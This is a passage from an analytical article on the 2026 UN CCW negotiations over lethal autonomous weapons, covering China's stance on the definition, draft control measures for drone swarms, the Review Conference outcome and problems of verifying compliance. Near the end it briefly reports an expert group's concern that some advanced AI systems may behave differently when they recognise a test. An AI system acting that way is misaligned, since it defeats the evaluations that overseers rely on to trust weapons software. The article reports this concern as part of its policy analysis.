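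The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. The following week Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

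### China and the definition

China made its most detailed remarks on 31 August, when delegations discussed the paragraph that describes a lethal autonomous weapon. The remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech-recognition software. The Chinese delegate probably spoke through an interpreter, so the transcript is more reliable for the substance of the remarks than for their exact words.

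The paragraph covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even if a person has set the potential targets or their characteristics beforehand. It excludes a weapon if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". An officer who sends twelve drones to hunt for missile launchers has set only the targets' characteristics, so the drones are autonomous weapons. An officer who marks ten particular radar stations on a map has determined a specific group, so the new rules would not apply to that attack, though the ordinary law of armed conflict would.

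China supported the overall structure, including the exclusion, but wanted to delete the sentence about characteristics. It called the sentence vague and feared it would cover missiles and other weapons in which people do intervene. China also wanted to state in the paragraph that these weapons are designed to kill people and can do so.

Both changes would have made it easier to exclude swarms from the definition. Without the sentence on characteristics, a government could argue that choosing "missile launchers" as a target type was itself human intervention. With the words about design, it could argue that its drones are designed to destroy vehicles and that the deaths of the crews are incidental. China's worry about missiles was still reasonable, because some radar-homing missiles are also given only a type of target. China also warned against a definition so narrow that it left loopholes.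 Russia also wanted wording on lethality, "causing death to a person", and the United States and India proposed "with lethal force".

Pakistan saw the opposite danger, that the exclusion could cancel the sentence before it, because armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. Its example was a munition that chooses its own attacks against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, which is very similar to the valley-road swarm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also feared that "group of targets" could mean tanks in general. Brazil noted that some drones can search for one specific target for hours or days, during which circumstances may change. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determine the time and circumstances of the attack.

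In a statement for the record on 4 September, reproduced in another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch settled several of these points. A specific group is one that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. He added that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, the valley-road swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon.

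A chair's statement carries less weight than the text itself, and a government could later dispute it. Still, China joined the consensus that evening despite having asked for something different on both points. This is some evidence of flexibility, although a government gives up little by accepting a non-binding text.

### Clauses that would apply to a swarm

The December draft lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control. Delegations later changed some of them, so the list shows what they were negotiating, not the final wording.

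| Measure in the December draft | Applied to the valley-road swarm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Only launchers and air-defence radars | The software takes a water tanker for a launcher |
| Limit the area | Only the valley | People live in the valley |
| Limit the duration | 40 minutes | A family arrives after the officer last looked |
| Limit the number of attacks | Three | All three hit the wrong vehicle |
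| No significant change to the mission without a person | The drones cannot add a target type or extend their time | States disagree about what is significant |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or similar | A stop command, or a timer | With only a timer, nobody can call off an attack |

The theory of control through preset limits already includes limits on area and time. A cap on the number of attacks adds protection that those limits lack, because it limits the damage even if the recognition software fails completely. If the software mistakes every truck for a launcher in low sun, a swarm capped at three attacks destroys at most three trucks.

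In a swarm, though, the drones have to share a count of attacks. If jamming cuts the links between them, each of the twelve may operate as if no other drone has attacked. Engineers could solve this by allowing only three particular drones to attack when the links fail. The other nine would be armed but unable to attack, which a commander may find hard to accept.

The "or" in the last row matters most after jamming. The swarm that loses its link after ten minutes and keeps attacking for another half hour would pass if each drone destroyed itself when its time ran out. China's 2022 working paper is stricter because it requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep both the ability to deactivate a weapon and an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission.

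At a UN meeting, the delegate of Türkiye, a NATO member, openly objected to a drafting change that might restrict weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy disrupts their communications. Chinese military authors make much the same argument for swarms.

Delegations also argued over the text's central phrase, which changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Kingdom favoured the new order because it thought it better described how the law applies to these weapons. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. In a further United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the new wording matters less than what happened to the measures under it.

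Some of those measures seem to have been dropped or cut back. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama regretted that the adopted report lacked some of the guidance on applying judgment and control in practice. France said the elements still missing included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Those limits would have been the text's closest equivalent to a rule against what China calls "evolution", one of the five traits it uses to define unacceptable weapons.

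### What the Red Cross wanted to add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

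This ban would cover a Chinese robot wolf that picks out and shoots people by itself, but not one whose operator approves every shot. The PLA has also requested software that finds camouflaged personnel. The ban would allow this software if it were used only for reconnaissance, but would prohibit connecting it to a weapon that fires without approval.

The ICRC's other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a drone strikes. A missile launcher remains military whatever it is doing. The valley-road swarm could therefore still attack launchers and air-defence radars, but an officer could not add ordinary trucks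 to its target list because the enemy was using them.

Neither addition would protect the water tanker, because both concern what a weapon is meant to attack, while the tanker is at risk because the software misidentifies it. They would not protect a family standing beside a real launcher either. On 3 September, in den Bosch went through his changes without mentioning either proposal.

### The Review Conference

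By then governments were already arguing about what should follow the expert group's report.

| Participant | On the draft, 31 August | On the next mandate, September | At the Review Conference, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supported the structure, wanted a narrower definition | Wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus | Jurist reports no Chinese position |
| Russia | Called the text a solid foundation, wanted lethality added | Wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion, saw no case for new restrictions | Raised procedural objections, argued that existing law suffices |
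| United States | Thought agreement on the definition was close, wanted lethality added | Wanted several more years, more sessions and voluntary exchanges | Preferred voluntary norms |
| States seeking a treaty, such as Austria and Brazil | Called the June text a sufficient basis for negotiations (in a joint statement) | Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate | Wanted a binding protocol |

In a short statement in September, China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and said it expected the conference to agree on a mandate "through consensus-based negotiations". The phrase referred to negotiating the mandate, not a treaty. The experts had now agreed on a description of the weapons, one of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' preconditions for negotiating a treaty, but China did not say whether it considered that condition met.

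The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed on Russia. In August, Russia had accepted the arrangements for non-governmental groups at the expert session on condition that they set no precedent for later meetings, which left it free to contest observers' rights at the conference.

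The talks ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to develop an international instrument, and left open whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

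Because the conference needed consensus, it postponed the question of legal force, which was one of the few steps both sides could accept. States seeking a treaty got a group that will draft an instrument, whereas the previous group only had to formulate elements of one. States opposing a treaty did not have to promise that the instrument would bind them, and they can refuse again in 2028 if that decision also requires consensus. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

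None of this shows what China wanted in November. Jurist's article does not mention China, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore news channel, also gives the United States and Russia as its examples of opponents. Under a consensus rule, a government that shares their objections can stay quiet and let them take the blame. Observers could not distinguish such a government from one that would have accepted a treaty mandate but did not care enough to fight for it.

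The September record clarifies China's position a little. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel "amongst" the key opponents of negotiations, which suggests that China was not leading the resistance. But China was also not among the 39 CCW members on whose behalf Brazil called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Why compliance is hard to check

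Even with a binding treaty, other governments would still have to find out whether a swarm complies with it. Two drones from the same factory could have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead, even if only one of them needs an officer's approval before it attacks. The difference may be a single software setting, which an army could change on all its drones in an afternoon after an inspection. Missile silos are easier to verify because inspectors can count them and new ones take years to build.

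Watching the drones fight would not show whether an officer had approved a strike either, because approved and unapproved strikes look the same on the ground. Even an attack under heavy jamming would not prove that a drone had acted without approval, since an officer may have approved the target before the link failed.

Some limits are easier to check than human approval. Inspectors could measure a drone's battery life and range, which cap how long it can search for targets and how large an area it can cover, whatever its software. But they would learn only the maximum. If a drone can fly for two hours but is limited to 20 minutes, that limit exists only in its software, so these measurements could not verify it.

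The law therefore relies mostly on governments to check their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, which include China but not the United States, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. They do not have to publish their findings and seldom do. In a debate on these reviews, Ukraine noted that some countries outside the protocol have effective procedures while some inside it have none, according to the United Nations transcript.

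A review can also go out of date. A military lawyer might approve a drone on the understanding that an officer confirms every target. If a later update removes that step, the approval no longer covers the weapon as it now works. The December draft would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. After the report was adopted, the United States and France both listed reviews of modified systems among the questions that needed more work. This leaves a gap in the review of updates that could let a swarm act without the approval it once needed.

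France said the report contains "verification measures". The closest equivalents in the December draft are reviews, tests and investigations that each state conducts on its own weapons and forces. No clause lets one state inspect another's. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

### Records, tests and exchanges

One possible remedy is to record, for every attack, the picture of the target, the software's label for it, the state of the radio link, the time, and the name of anyone who approved the strike. Such a record could expose careless approval as well as missing approval. For example, if an officer approved a strike two seconds after the picture arrived, the officer could not credibly claim to have studied it.

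A drone that dives into its target destroys its own record, so it has to transmit the data first. Jamming may prevent this, so records would most often be missing for attacks that software carried out alone. Neighbouring drones could carry copies home if their short-range links still worked. If the attack was a mistake, the army responsible would then hold the evidence and could alter or withhold it.

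The experts in Geneva were wary of going far in this direction. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep a requirement that systems be traceable. The United Kingdom explained that engineers use "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct how an AI system reached its output, and suggested referring only to explainability. Robert in den Bosch cut the paragraph on investigating incidents to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

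Publishing test results would let outsiders judge whether an officer had reason to trust the software. The tests would have to be much larger than the televised Atlas demonstration, which showed one hit. To be 95% confident that software attacks the wrong object less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

The trials would also have to resemble war. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while the United Kingdom would have required simulations only "when necessary". INHR, an organisation that convenes experts from leading military AI states, added that some advanced systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. Armies also have a good reason to keep secret what confuses their software, since an enemy could use that information to hide. If the PLA disclosed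 that its drones confuse water tankers with launchers, its opponents might disguise launchers as tankers, putting real tankers at greater risk.

A software fingerprint could reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A standard formula turns the drone's program into a short code, and changing even one setting gives a completely different code. Inspectors could record the code after a test and check it again months later without reading the program. A match would show that the software had not changed, but only if the drone reported its current code, and it could be programmed to repeat the old one. The inspectors would also need to have seen the right tests.

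Governments seem most willing to accept voluntary measures. The United Kingdom thought that sharing how states conduct legal reviews could build international confidence in the standards behind them. The United States proposed exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons and called these a "confidence building and transparency measure". India wanted a forum where countries could compare how they carry out the agreed elements.

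China could publish which rank may release a swarm, or what its drones do when they lose their link, without revealing any code. It could also invite observers to a test range to watch a jammed swarm fly home. That would prove that the drones can return, but not that they would do so over Taiwan. Still, a public rule would give foreign governments something to hold China to, and give a Chinese officer a reason to object to an order that breaks it.

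### The arms-race argument

The difficulty of checking compliance worsens the prisoner's dilemma that PLA Daily described in 2020. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to accept a limit on its swarms if it cannot verify that the other side is complying. Geopolitechs attributes American reluctance about international rules on military AI to fear of losing a technological lead.

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases. The directive would probably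 permit a swarm limited to a preset area, time and target type if the swarm passed review. For outside observers, the directive's main advantage over Chinese policy is that it is public.

The United States is building swarms too. Its Replicator program, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, expressly to offset China's advantage in numbers. In 2024 the Pentagon hired companies to write software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of uncrewed machines. Chinese planners can learn as little about who would approve an attack from reading about these projects as American planners can from the Atlas broadcast, so both have reason to assume that the other side's swarms would attack without human approval.

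The arms-race argument against requiring human approval is strongest when there are only seconds to act, as in shooting down incoming drones. An officer attacking a destroyer or a fixed radar station usually has minutes or hours, so requiring approval would be little disadvantage. The argument also depends on the side with fewer limits having an advantage, but a swarm that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes its drones and may hit its own troops.

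Some limits could survive without trust between the two countries. A timer that disarms a lost drone, for example, protects the army that launched it, because its own soldiers may later cross the same ground. A rule requiring human approval before attacking any moving target is much harder to maintain without trust, because an army that follows it gives up speed and cannot see whether its opponent has done the same.
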